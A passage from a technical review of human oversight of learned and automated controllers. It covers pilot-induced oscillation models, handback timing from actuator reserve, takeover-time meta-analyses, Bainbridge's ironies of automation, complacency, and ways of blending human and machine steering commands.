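Here c is a positive constant, and x(t − τ) is the vehicle's motion one reaction delay ago, when the person decided on the command now taking effect. The gain stops changing once the vehicle moves as the crossover model predicts. Earlier adaptive models used rules based on expert judgement, but Tohidi and Yildiz derive their rule mathematically and prove that e shrinks to zero if the person's delay is short enough.

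Tohidi and Yildiz tested the model with eleven students, who used a joystick and a laptop to follow a signal made of seven sine waves. After 70 seconds the machine changed. In one condition it went from 4/(s + 1) to 6/(s + 0.5), which raises its gain near the crossover frequency by about half. With the crossover frequency of 4.5 rad/s and the delay of 0.3 seconds they used, the crossover model remains stable only if the gain rises by less than 16%, so under that model a student who didn't adapt would have started a growing oscillation.

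The experiment covered three types of machine, each with a sudden and a gradual change. For the sudden change above, the average difference between the model's output and the students' was −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.032 to 0.019. The interval included zero in all six conditions, and Tohidi and Yildiz conclude that the model agrees with the data.

This test is much weaker than it looks because it averages signed differences over time. If the model is too high for one second and too low by the same amount the next, the errors cancel. The signal swings evenly about zero, so even a model that never moved the joystick might pass. Better evidence for the model is that its output almost always stayed between the students' highest and lowest outputs at the same moment, and reasonably close to their average. Tohidi and Yildiz judged this by eye and did not report how large the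 error typically was from moment to moment.

#### When both adapt

Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, say that earlier models of this kind do not suit adaptive controllers because they assume that the pilot is controlling a linear system. In their model, an adapting person in an outer loop commands an adaptive controller in an inner loop. They prove that there is a limit on the person's delay below which the errors stay bounded, but an engineer still has to check that a real person's delay is below that limit. The proof also assumes that the person is well trained on the undamaged vehicle and knows their own delay.

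#### Applying this to a trained network

Many learned controllers keep the same weights while they operate, so they do not adapt in this sense, and an engineer can use the ordinary crossover calculation. The engineer adds small sine waves to the person's command, records how the vehicle responds with the network running, and calculates the phase margin for a plausible range of human gains and delays. Because a network's response can depend on the situation and the size of the input, the engineer would have to repeat the measurement across speeds, road conditions and command sizes.

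If the network keeps learning during operation, the operator and the network may both be adapting, and there is less evidence about this case. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) mentions occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations in flight tests of an adaptive network. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a remedy that adjusts the gain on the pilot's commands to suppress oscillations and applies a force to the stick to signal that it is active.

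The models therefore support predictions of oscillation only when a practised person is continuously correcting an error and the engineer knows the controller's gain and delay near the crossover frequency.

### Using actuator reserve to time a handback

Operator models can also help a designer decide when an autopilot should hand over. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, object that present autopilots disconnect once they can no longer cope, which may be the worst moment for the pilot to take over. They propose watching the "capacity for maneuver", the control movement that the actuators still have in reserve:

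reserve = 1 − |u|/u_max

Here u is the current command and u_max is the largest command the actuator can carry out. If the lane-following car has a cap of 0.2 degrees and the policy is steering at 0.15 degrees, its reserve is 25%.

The switching rule uses how fast the reserve changes. Engineers first record normal flights and calculate the mean m and standard deviation σ of this rate. The software then computes:

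F = (rate of change of the reserve − m)/(3σ)

A filter smooths F, and the pilot should take over when the smoothed value reaches 1 or −1, which means the rate is three standard deviations from normal. For the more severe of two simulated faults, the limits were a fall of 0.086 or a rise of 0.142 per second. The smoothing prevents brief disturbances from triggering a handback, but delays the response to slow changes by about two-thirds of a second.

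Fifteen people, including one airline pilot, tested the severe fault, and three tested a milder one. Participants watched an autopilot keep a marker on a moving target, and when they heard a sound, they pressed a button and took over with a joystick. Eraslan and colleagues compared playing the sound at three different times and also ran each case with a simulated pilot.

| Fault | Time from fault to sound | Tracking error, simulated pilot | Tracking error, people | Transfer score |
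|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0 s | 319 | 354 | 82 |
| Severe | 1.1 s (reserve rule) | 318 | 348 | 26 |
| Severe | 5.5 s | 363 | 383 | 216 |
| Mild | 0 s | 297 | 236 | 209 |
| Mild | 6.2 s (reserve rule) | 243 | 217 | 203 |
| Mild | 10 s | 281 | 259 | 196 |

Without a takeover, the autopilot's error was 478 with the severe fault and 408 with the mild one, so taking over helped in every case. For the severe fault, the simulated pilot predicted people's errors to within 10% and, like them, did worst after a late alert. For the mild fault, its predictions were off by up to 26%, and it did worst after the immediate alert, whereas the three people did worst after the late one. Eraslan and colleagues acknowledge that tracking error did not differ significantly between the reserve rule and an immediate alert for either fault.

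They base their case for the reserve rule partly on the transfer score, which is supposed to measure how smooth the change of control is. It compares the error in the ten seconds after the fault with the error in the ten seconds before it. But the autopilot was still flying for at least part of the ten seconds after the fault. With the late alert, people took control 6.6 seconds after the severe fault and 11.1 seconds after the mild one. The late-alert score for the mild fault therefore includes no human control, and it is the best of the three scores for that fault.

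The low score of 26 may come partly from where the target happened to be when people took over. To separate this from the effect of the rule, the experimenters would have to vary the target's path and the time of the fault.

#### What the reserve leaves out

The autopilot on its own had both the largest reserve and the largest error in the experiment, because it did not use its actuators enough to deal with the fault. A learned controller can fail the same way, since its reserve may look normal while it mistakenly tracks a tar seam. The rule can detect unusually heavy actuator use, but it misses a controller that tracks the wrong target with ordinary actuator use.

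The experiment also did not test whether pilots can sense the reserve for themselves. Eraslan and colleagues present the switching rule as a model of the pilot's perception, but they calculated the switching moment in advance and signaled it with a sound, so their results apply to a system that alerts the pilot.

#### Keeping the autopilot in control

Eraslan and colleagues also tested an arrangement without a handback. Ten of the same participants supervised an adaptive autopilot in a simulated F-16 whose control surfaces dropped to 20% and then 15% of their normal effectiveness. The participants used a lever to set a number from 1 to 20. Higher numbers preserved more of the actuators' reserve but made the aircraft follow its commands less closely.

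After the faults, altitude error rose by 0.005 with the participants' settings and by 0.10 when the same type of autopilot had a fixed setting. But the fixed setting was 50, far outside the range participants could choose from, so the advantage may come from a better setting rather than from human judgement. Comparing the participants' results with a fixed setting of 10, for example, would help to separate the two explanations. The participants had also learned in training which settings suited each severity of fault, and a sound and a coloured line alerted them to each fault as it occurred.

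Designers can use a simulated pilot to rule out alert times that are clearly too late, and they can use the reserve to detect some actuator faults. The experiments do not show that the reserve rule gives a better alert time than alerting immediately, or that it works for errors in a policy's perception.

### The first seconds after a handback

A handback is a sudden change of controlled element. Suppose a driver has been steering with a weight of 0.3 in the combined command and has learned to make large movements to compensate. When the software gives the driver full weight, each movement has 3.3 times its previous effect. Leaving aside the controller's own corrections, a driver like the person in the first table can tolerate slightly less than a doubling of that effect. The crossover model predicts an oscillation that doubles in amplitude about every 0.4 seconds until the driver adapts.

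Whether the car leaves its lane depends on how fast the driver adapts. In 2009 Hess, who developed the structural pilot model, published a model of how pilots respond to sudden changes in vehicle dynamics, and he published a further version in 2016. Eraslan and colleagues' simulated pilot adapts by the rules in the 2016 version, so their experiment also tests those rules in a handback. However, they calculated the tracking error over the whole period from the fault to the end of the run. With the severe fault, that period was 130 seconds, and the first five seconds were only 4% of it. A model could be badly wrong about those five seconds and still predict the overall error well.

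Their participants were also unusually well prepared. They had done three 90-second practice runs and were waiting for the sound, but still took about a second to press the button. The students who tested the adaptive pilot model were even better prepared. They had been controlling the machine for 70 seconds when it changed, and had already experienced three such changes in a 200-second practice run.

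When the policy had full authority, the driver had no feedback loop before the handback, so there is no earlier response to adapt. Their hands may be off the wheel, and they may not know where the car is in its lane. A model of sudden change describes how someone replaces one way of steering with another, so it doesn't cover a driver who has to start steering from nothing.

#### Why the first seconds are hard to measure

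Measuring a person's response at a given frequency requires recording at least one full cycle. A cycle lasts 6.3 seconds at 1 rad/s and 63 seconds at 0.1 rad/s, the frequency of the slowest wave in the students' signal. In the first two seconds after a handback, researchers can record only about a third of a cycle at 1 rad/s.

Some methods can model people whose responses change. One that Tohidi and Yildiz mention fits a pilot model to short sections of a recording. Using shorter sections makes the timing of a change more precise, but each section contains less information about what the person was doing. Repeating the same handback with many people would provide more data, although each person can be surprised only once or twice.

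Recent work does not necessarily address this problem. Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, estimate a pilot model from six 15-second simulator runs in which a pilot moves a hovering drone 10 or 20 metres to a marker. They choose the model's constants to reproduce the drone's motion under human control, because a model fitted only to the stick movements never brought the drone to its goal. They mention emergency landings after helicopter engine failure as a reason to model pilots, but their pilot is in control from the start, the drone stabilises itself, and the model's constants stay fixed.

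Software might instead learn a model of the particular person it works with. *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) presents a method for inferring from a pilot's commands what the pilot is trying to minimise, such as error or effort. The "pilot" in the test was an automatic controller of exactly the type the method assumes, and the paper calls for experiments with people. The method also needs test signals strong enough to be informative without annoying the pilot. Even if it works with people, it can learn only while the person is controlling, so after half an hour of automated driving, its newest data about the driver would be half an hour old.

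The models and experiments are best treated as a best case for the first seconds of a takeover. A prepared person with a joystick at hand needs about a second to take over and then more time to adapt. A driver who was looking elsewhere is unlikely to be faster.

### Noticing, deciding and understanding

A tracking model assumes the person can already see the error and knows they must correct it. It has no term for where people look or how likely they think a failure is, so it can't predict whether a supervisor will notice a rare failure after hours without one. Researchers have to measure that in experiments.

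Even a person who notices a failure may not act. A driver who sees the car drift may wait for the policy to correct itself, as it has many times before. Whether the driver steps in depends on how much they trust the policy and what they expect to happen if they intervene. The optimal control model includes a trade-off between accuracy and effort, but only for someone who is already controlling. The decision rules earlier in the report give the best time to intervene under assumed probabilities and losses, but people may intervene at quite different times.

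The optimal control model is also hard to apply when the operator is unfamiliar with the controller's policy. It gives its simulated person the machine's own equations because it assumes that real operators have learned them through practice. Nobody has such equations for a network that steers from camera images. A researcher could represent a driver's misunderstanding by giving the simulated person incorrect equations, but the model does not specify which ones would be realistic.

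#### Could evidence-accumulation models fill the gap?

A defender of the models could reply that the braking models already cover part of this, since expectations are easy to add. If long experience of reliable automation raises the threshold in the earlier braking example from 1 to 1.5, the driver who starts watching at 50 metres brakes at 24 metres instead of 30, and has to decelerate at 2.1 m/s² instead of 1.6. The model can also represent a driver who looks away, by stopping the accumulation until they look back.

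This is a reasonable starting point for research, but researchers have to measure the threshold in people supervising a policy. The model also needs a substitute for looming when a policy follows the wrong lane marking, such as a growing gap between where the car is going and where the driver would have steered, which would require knowing the driver's intended path. Because real failures are rare, researchers would have to stage them, which makes people expect failures.

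#### Tasks without anything to track

The tracking models do not apply to a person supervising a software agent. When a coding agent edits a file, the supervisor has no continuously visible error to reduce and no control that changes it smoothly, so a crossover frequency has no meaning. The delays come from reading the code and working out what it does, which takes minutes rather than tenths of a second, and a mistake may stay hidden until someone runs a particular test.

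Evidence accumulation might apply loosely, since a reviewer who finds one odd change after another may eventually stop the agent. But the reviewer chooses which files to open, so the evidence depends on where they look as well as on what the agent did. Yan and colleagues' model of coding agents suits this kind of task, but it assumes an idealised supervisor.

### Assumptions that a learned policy can break

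Even for continuous steering, a learned policy may not be the kind of machine that the models assume.

The crossover model assumes that the machine responds smoothly and roughly in proportion, so that twice the command has about twice the effect. A network can be much more sensitive in some situations than in others. Doubling the sensitivity can be enough to start an oscillation, so a policy that is twice as sensitive on wet roads as on average could make the loop unstable there even if its average response looked safe. A policy that suddenly switches from following one lane marking to following another is worse, because its command jumps and the person gets no gradual error to correct. Habboush and Yildiz blame the nonlinear behaviour of adaptive controllers for their bad interactions with pilots in flight tests.

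The usual measurements also assume that the machine stays the same, or changes slowly enough for the person to keep up. In Tohidi and Yildiz's experiment, the machine changed once, mid-run, and then stayed the same. A policy that behaves differently in shade and in sunlight might switch behavior every few seconds on a tree-lined road, and the driver would still be adapting to the last change when the next came. A software update happens while the car is parked, so a driver with outdated habits sees no sudden change that might prompt them to adapt.

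Practice also matters. The NASA pilot was a professional, and his rating still improved from 5 to 3 within one flight. Someone who mostly supervises a policy gets used to how the vehicle handles with the policy running, but after a handback they have to control it without the policy, which they have rarely practiced. Regular manual driving would help, and so would a policy that doesn't change the feel of the controls when it disconnects. Neither would prepare the person for a kind of policy failure they have never seen.

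The table gives the verdict on each inference and the test conditions behind it.

| Question | Applicable model | Test conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a person and a learned inner loop oscillate together? | Crossover model; adaptive pilot models | Practised people tracking a signal through machines with simple formulas, including eleven students whose machine changed mid-run | Supported if the person is practised and engineers have measured the controller's gain and delay |
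| When should an autopilot hand back control? | Actuator reserve with a simulated pilot | Fifteen people with a severe fault and three with a mild one, all alerted by a sound | Partly supported: a late alert was worst for people with both faults, but the reserve rule did not clearly beat an immediate alert |
| How well will a person control the vehicle in the first seconds? | Models of sudden change in the controlled element | People who were already controlling, or were waiting for a signal | Weakly supported, as an optimistic limit |
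| Will a supervisor notice a rare failure? | None yet; evidence accumulation might be extended | Drivers reacting to a slowing vehicle ahead | Not supported |
| Will the supervisor decide to intervene? | None; decision theory gives the best choice, not the likely one | No tracking experiment gave people this choice | Not supported |
| Will a person understand an unfamiliar policy? | None; the optimal control model assumes the person knows the machine | People who had practised on the machine | Not supported |
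| How well will a person supervise a software agent? | No tracking model applies | No continuous error to track | Not supported |

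## Simulator experiments on noticing failures and taking over

Researchers mostly use simulators to study whether supervisors notice failures and how well they take over. In a simulator, they can stage the same failure for many people and change one condition at a time without putting anyone in danger. Many of these experiments bear on an argument made in the early 1980s about industrial plants.

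### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her examples come from process plants and aircraft. The argument has seven premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, who has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Manual skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may set the process oscillating, as a beginner would.
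3. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through using it. People taught in a classroom without practice will not understand or remember much of it.
4. Someone who is controlling a process has a picture of its current state in their head, which takes time to build up. Some operators come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
5. Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
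6. Designers use a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, so the person can't check its decisions as it makes them.
7. A takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge concludes that the operator's task is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Operators get less practice when the automation fails less often, so those who oversee the most successful systems may need the most training.

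Not every premise applies to learned controllers. The sixth depends on engineers being able to fully specify the right decision. Nobody can do that for a network that steers from camera images, and a driver watching the road can often see that the car is following an old lane marking. The fifth premise comes from laboratory tasks in which people watched for rare signals. A motorway gives a driver more to look at than a dial does, but a driver who is looking at the scenery is not monitoring the policy.

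Bainbridge also warns that automation can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it. Suppose a tyre slowly loses air and pulls the car to the right. The policy steers a little further left each minute, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane until the policy reaches its 0.2-degree cap. The driver sees a problem only then, when the car is already hard to steer. Monitoring the actuator reserve, as in the previous section, would reveal this fault earlier.

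The obvious remedies have problems. An alarm can replace human monitoring, but somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often would keep people alert, but they would stop trusting it. Bainbridge prefers a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice in a simulator. She wants an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds.

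*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument and reports no new experiment. About thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Does steering help people notice a failure?

If Bainbridge is right, a person controlling a machine should notice some failures sooner than a person watching an autopilot. Wickens and Kessel, in *The effects of participatory mode and task workload on the detection of dynamic system failures*, tested this with three people. Each either controlled a simulated system or monitored an autopilot controlling it, and had to report when the system suddenly began to respond differently. In a later version with five people, those in control detected the changes faster and were only slightly less accurate.

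*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) repeated the comparison with eighteen people. This time the people in control were both faster and more accurate at detecting failures. Practice at controlling the system also made people better at monitoring it, but practice at monitoring didn't help people detect failures when they were in control. This supports Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never worked without the automation.

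Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, also found that people in control had an advantage when the task was to keep a single error near zero. But in a simulator of a large jet, people noticed deviations in heading and pitch sooner when the autopilot was flying.

The type of failure may explain the difference. Suppose a fault halves a vehicle's response to steering. If an autopilot keeps steering as before, its crossover frequency falls from 4 to 2 rad/s, and by the approximation given earlier, the error grows from 14% to 29% of a slow disturbance. A person monitoring the autopilot has to notice that an irregular wobble has doubled in size, while a person steering can feel that each movement of the wheel has half its usual effect. A deviation from the flight path gives a pilot no such clue through the controls, and a pilot flying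 manually also causes small deviations that can hide the one due to the failure.

Workload may matter too, because landing a large jet by hand leaves much less attention to spare than correcting a single error. The experiments differed in both the failure and the workload, so they can't show which was responsible.

In all of these experiments, people knew that failures would occur and that their job was to report them. The results therefore compare people in control with people who were monitoring attentively. A driver who has supervised a policy for months without incident may be much less attentive.

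### Complacency

People who trust reliable automation too much monitor it too little, which researchers call complacency. They often miss the first failure after a long period without one. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a related problem, the difficulty people have resuming a task after being out of the loop. In their experiment, higher levels of automation reduced people's situation awareness (their grasp of what was going on) and their performance after the automation failed. An intermediate level worked best.

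Complacency can be rational, because the less often automation fails, the less reason a driver has to watch it. Suppose a missed failure does 100 units of harm, a watching driver would prevent it, and the effort of watching for a minute is equivalent to 0.01 units of harm. If one minute in 1,000 contains a failure, a minute of watching prevents 0.1 units of harm on average, so it is worth the effort. If only one minute in 100,000 contains a failure, it prevents 0.001 units on average, which is less than the effort.

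The driver has to know the failure rate to make this judgement, and a long trouble-free period is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. After 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) without a failure, a driver can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 failures per 1,000 minutes. The count has to start again after a software update, because the failure rate may have changed. The driver may also fail to consider the harm to other people on the road.

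### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They called the pattern they expected the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise it as follows. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

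The 2014 analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated this order with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measured value always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
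| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit is better established than the harm. The analysis used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, only the first result would be significant at the 5% level. The correlations measure how consistently performance fell, but not by how much.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among the six experiments in which automation crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six measured that performance, and members of the same team ran both. A lane-following policy is well past this boundary, so the finding would be important if other laboratories confirmed it.

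*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some independent support. In its partly automated condition, the computer located and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

#### The nuclear control room

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power station, where a computer system helped them carry out procedures. The researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. More automation didn't harm the crews' performance after a failure or change their workload as predicted, and it improved their situation awareness.

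Wickens and colleagues accept that most earlier evidence came from simpler tasks. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. But they object that the control-room experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the power station failed to close while the computer system kept working. Better support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of what happens when the support itself gives wrong instructions.

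Their second objection is that the study measured situation awareness by asking crews how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, a result that Jamieson and Skraaning discounted.

They also question whether eight crews for each order of conditions were enough to detect an effect. When eight crews each work under two conditions, a difference must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so smaller but important effects could easily be missed. However, a shortage of crews is a poor explanation for the improvement in situation awareness, because that result was statistically detectable and went against the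 prediction.

Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and stood by their conclusion that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that data from simple tasks therefore can't predict how people will perform in complex systems.

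The objection about what failed is the most relevant to learned controllers. When a policy follows a tar seam, the automation itself is wrong, as it was in the experiments behind the lumberjack effect. But most of those experiments didn't use experienced operators, and in the control-room study the automation didn't fail. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to give professional crews a support system that sometimes gives wrong instructions, and measure performance before and after it does so.

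### The stages of a takeover

A person who notices a failure still has several things to do before they are in control. For a driver, taking over has five stages, which can overlap.

| Stage | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Perceives a request or a sign of trouble | Time until the eyes start to move |
| Looking | Turns their eyes to the road and takes in the traffic | Time until the eyes reach the road |
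| Hands on | Puts down what they are holding and takes the wheel | Time until the hands reach the wheel |
| Deciding | Chooses whether to brake or steer | Time until the first real brake or steering input |
| Stabilising | Brings the car under steady control | Lane position, acceleration and distance from a collision |

Some people notice a failure but choose the wrong response. In Vreuls and colleagues' 1968 study of autopilot failures, pilots sometimes disconnected the autopilot for the wrong axis, for example roll when the fault was in pitch. Others disconnected the whole autopilot when only part of it had failed.

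In driving research, "takeover time" usually ends at the fourth stage. It runs from the request, or from the event that calls for action, to the driver's first intervention. Many studies define that intervention as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal 10% of the way, so a driver can be counted as having taken over while still swerving.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

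Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. In one study, drivers had to brake as soon as a red stop sign appeared and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Neither figure measures how fast a person can regain control of a car in traffic.

The table gives average differences between conditions within the same study, where researchers changed one factor and held the others constant. The rows for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from only four or five studies.

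| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only | −1.41 s |

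Much of the delay with handheld devices seems to come from moving the arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move from the other task to the controls than to perceive and understand the takeover request. They advise against handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

Age had no consistent effect, even though older people react more slowly on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly when they don't strictly need to, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

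#### More time, slower takeovers

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. An earlier review of 25 studies found average takeover times of 1.1, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.0 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with more time can check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they act. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they choose to.

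Takeover time is hard to use as a measure of safety. A slow takeover may mean that the driver is confused or is carefully checking the traffic, and a fast one may be a panicked swerve. Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload braked or steered quickly but dangerously.

A very short budget also limits the takeover times that researchers can record. If the car hits an obstacle after three seconds, no takeover time can be longer than that. Drivers who never react are left out of the average, so the average can look best in the conditions where the most people fail.

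#### Comparing takeover time with the time available

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Its baseline is an urgent request by sound at SAE Level 3 or above, made to a driver who is doing a visual task without a handheld device and doesn't have to allow for other traffic. The model estimates that this driver takes over in 2.15 seconds on average. The effects multiply, so holding a device and having to allow for other traffic together raise the average to about 3.3 seconds. If the request also comes without sound, the average rises to about 4.0 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 120 metres.

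The lane-following car has less time than that. Even with both caps in place, a wrong steering command would take it to the line in about 2.1 seconds, which is about when the average driver would first touch the brake or steering wheel. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the software detects the error at once and sounds an alarm.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses and is common for reaction times. One driver in a hundred then takes more than 5.8 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 7.7. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever raises the average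 probably raises the slowest times too. But a driver who has fallen asleep may not fit any such distribution, and Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

#### Steering after the first input

The meta-analysis covers only takeover time, so it can't show how long drivers need before they steer steadily. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills and the crossover model are both reasons to expect a delay. To measure it, researchers have to keep recording after the first input and compare each driver's steering with their own steering before the automation was switched on.

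An AI controller can share control continuously with the driver instead of handing it back suddenly. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which sharing control through forces on the steering wheel worked better than switching between supervision and manual control.

### Failures without a request

In a silent failure, such as following a tar seam, the controller sends no request and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

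When researchers compared takeovers with and without a request within one study, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with a request. Across studies, average takeover time was 2.40 seconds in the 34 conditions without a request and 2.75 seconds in the 486 conditions with one. Those averages are misleading because studies without a request more often used partial automation, in which drivers were supposed to be watching the road already, and studies with a request more often gave drivers another task.

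Even that figure probably understates the benefit of a request. To time a takeover without one, researchers need a clear starting point, such as the car ahead starting to brake, which attracts attention by itself. Drivers get no such signal when their car gradually follows the wrong marking, and some may not notice at all, just as most operators in the ground-robot experiment missed the change of control.

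For silent failures, the share of drivers who have taken over by each moment is more useful than the average takeover time. Suppose eight of ten drivers take over after an average of 2.4 seconds, and the other two never do and leave their lane. The average is still 2.4 seconds because it includes only the drivers who took over.

Noticing a failure also depends on whether drivers watch the road when the rules say they should. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Some found a problem with mental workload, while others found that it was about the same as in manual driving. Designers can't safely assume that a Level 2 driver will be looking ahead when a silent failure begins.

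### From simulators to real supervision

Controlled experiments can show what causes a delay. If researchers randomly assign people to hold a phone or keep their hands free, and give both groups the same emergency, the difference in takeover time comes from the phone. Zhang and colleagues expect such effects to go in the same direction on real roads, but not necessarily to be the same size. Nearly all their studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

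Takeover times in a simulator may be longer or shorter than on the road, so no single correction would convert one to the other. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to act. But they also expect something to happen, which may speed them up, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Since drivers were about a second faster the second time, averages that include repeated takeovers are probably too short for a driver who has never experienced one.

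The rarity of failures is harder to reproduce. If a policy fails once in 3,000 hours, a driver who uses it for 300 hours a year will meet one failure in ten years, on average. An experiment with one failure in half an hour has a failure rate 6,000 times as high. Researchers could use longer sessions, but they can't keep volunteers in a simulator for years, and raising the failure rate changes the trust they want to study.

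In most of these experiments, the researchers also choose the failure in advance, such as lane markings that end or two crashed cars that block the road, and give the driver a fixed time to respond. A learned policy can fail in ways nobody planned. It may drift gradually, recover and drift again, so the driver can't tell whether to intervene. The maze experiment by Crockett and colleagues came closer to this because its robot made its own mistakes, but that robot could wait for help.

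Letting a learned policy fail on its own in a driving simulator would make the failures more realistic but harder to compare, because each participant would see different ones. Researchers could instead record a policy's real errors and replay the moments leading up to them, so that every participant faces the same mistake. The recordings would still leave out errors that nobody had noticed.

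## Experiments on combining human and machine commands

When a person and a machine share control, the person never stops steering, which may avoid the long delays of a takeover. But two sensible commands can combine into a bad one. Researchers have tested several ways to prevent this, and some have used shared control to return control to the person gradually.

### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

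Most blending uses the weighted average introduced earlier, u = λ·u_h + (1 − λ)·u_c, where λ is the person's share. Suppose a crate lies in the middle of a wide road. The person steers to pass 3 metres to the left of its centre, and the machine steers to pass 3 metres to the right. Both paths are safe, because the car's centre needs to be only 1.9 metres from the crate's centre. If the sideways distance is proportional to the steering command, the blended command takes the car 6λ − 3 metres to the left of the crate's centre. Equal weights therefore send the car straight into the crate, and it hits the crate whenever λ is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

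Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to an assumption hidden in the average. In his alternative, the machine gives every possible path f a probability p(f), which is higher for safer and more efficient paths. It then multiplies this by a score for agreement with the person's path h:

score = p(f) × exp(−(h − f)²/(2γ))

This version is simplified, since the full model also allows for uncertainty about what the person will do. The vehicle follows the path with the highest score. Suppose the machine gives the right-hand path a probability of 0.6, the left-hand path 0.4 and the middle path 0, so that the middle path always scores 0. With γ at 4, the left-hand path scores 0.4 and the right-hand path less than 0.01, so the vehicle goes left, as the person wants.

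If the machine's probabilities instead form a single bell curve, a weighted average of the two paths scores best, and Trautman's method becomes ordinary blending. Blending therefore assumes that the machine has one good path and that paths near it are nearly as good. That assumption fails with the crate, where the path halfway between two good ones is the worst.

Trautman's method still requires a designer to decide how much authority the machine has, by choosing γ. When γ is above about 44, the right-hand path scores higher and the machine overrules the person.

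Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) argued for blending, which they called a "common lens" for many existing methods of shared control. Their approach also predicts what the person is trying to do. If the machine correctly predicts that the person will pass on the left and plans its own path accordingly, the average is safe too. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a newer probabilistic method for navigation, cites their work among approaches that have performed well in cluttered surroundings. Trautman objects that such methods can use one estimate of the person's intention to plan the machine's path and another to compute the average, with nothing to ensure that the two agree.

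Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, illustrates his method with thought experiments. In one, a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. The machine gives zero probability to paths into oncoming traffic, so the car ignores the driver. In another, someone steering a robot through a crowd towards a lift hears that the lift is coming, so the crowd is about to clear. A controller that blended human and machine commands but rejected unsafe ones would ignore this person. Trautman's method keeps a small probability for the route through the crowd, so the person's command can lead the robot to take it.

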